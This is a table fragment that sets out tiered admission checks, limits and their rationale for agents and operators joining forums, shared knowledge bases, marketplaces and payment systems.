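|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion forum | Light: a working email address or account | Low posting caps at first; moderators can hide posts | Bad posts are cheap to remove, and a stricter check could drive away many good contributors and those who need anonymity |
| Shared knowledge base | Moderate: a lasting identifier, an operator who can be contacted and may use a pseudonym, and a short trial | New entries wait for review; newcomers can't approve other agents' work | One false entry can mislead every agent that reads it, but reviewers can catch it before publication |
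| Marketplace | Moderate for buyers with small orders, who can offer a deposit or start slowly; strict for sellers paid in advance, who must verify their company | Caps for each operator, payment held until delivery, and random reviews | Fraud costs real money, but caps and deposits can cover much of the loss without excluding small firms |
| Payments or infrastructure | Very strict: a verified legal identity, signed permission, declared parts with attestation where possible, and tests | Permanent limits, and a person's approval for anything irreversible | One wrongful admission can cost more than a hundred wrongful rejections, and probation can't undo the damage |
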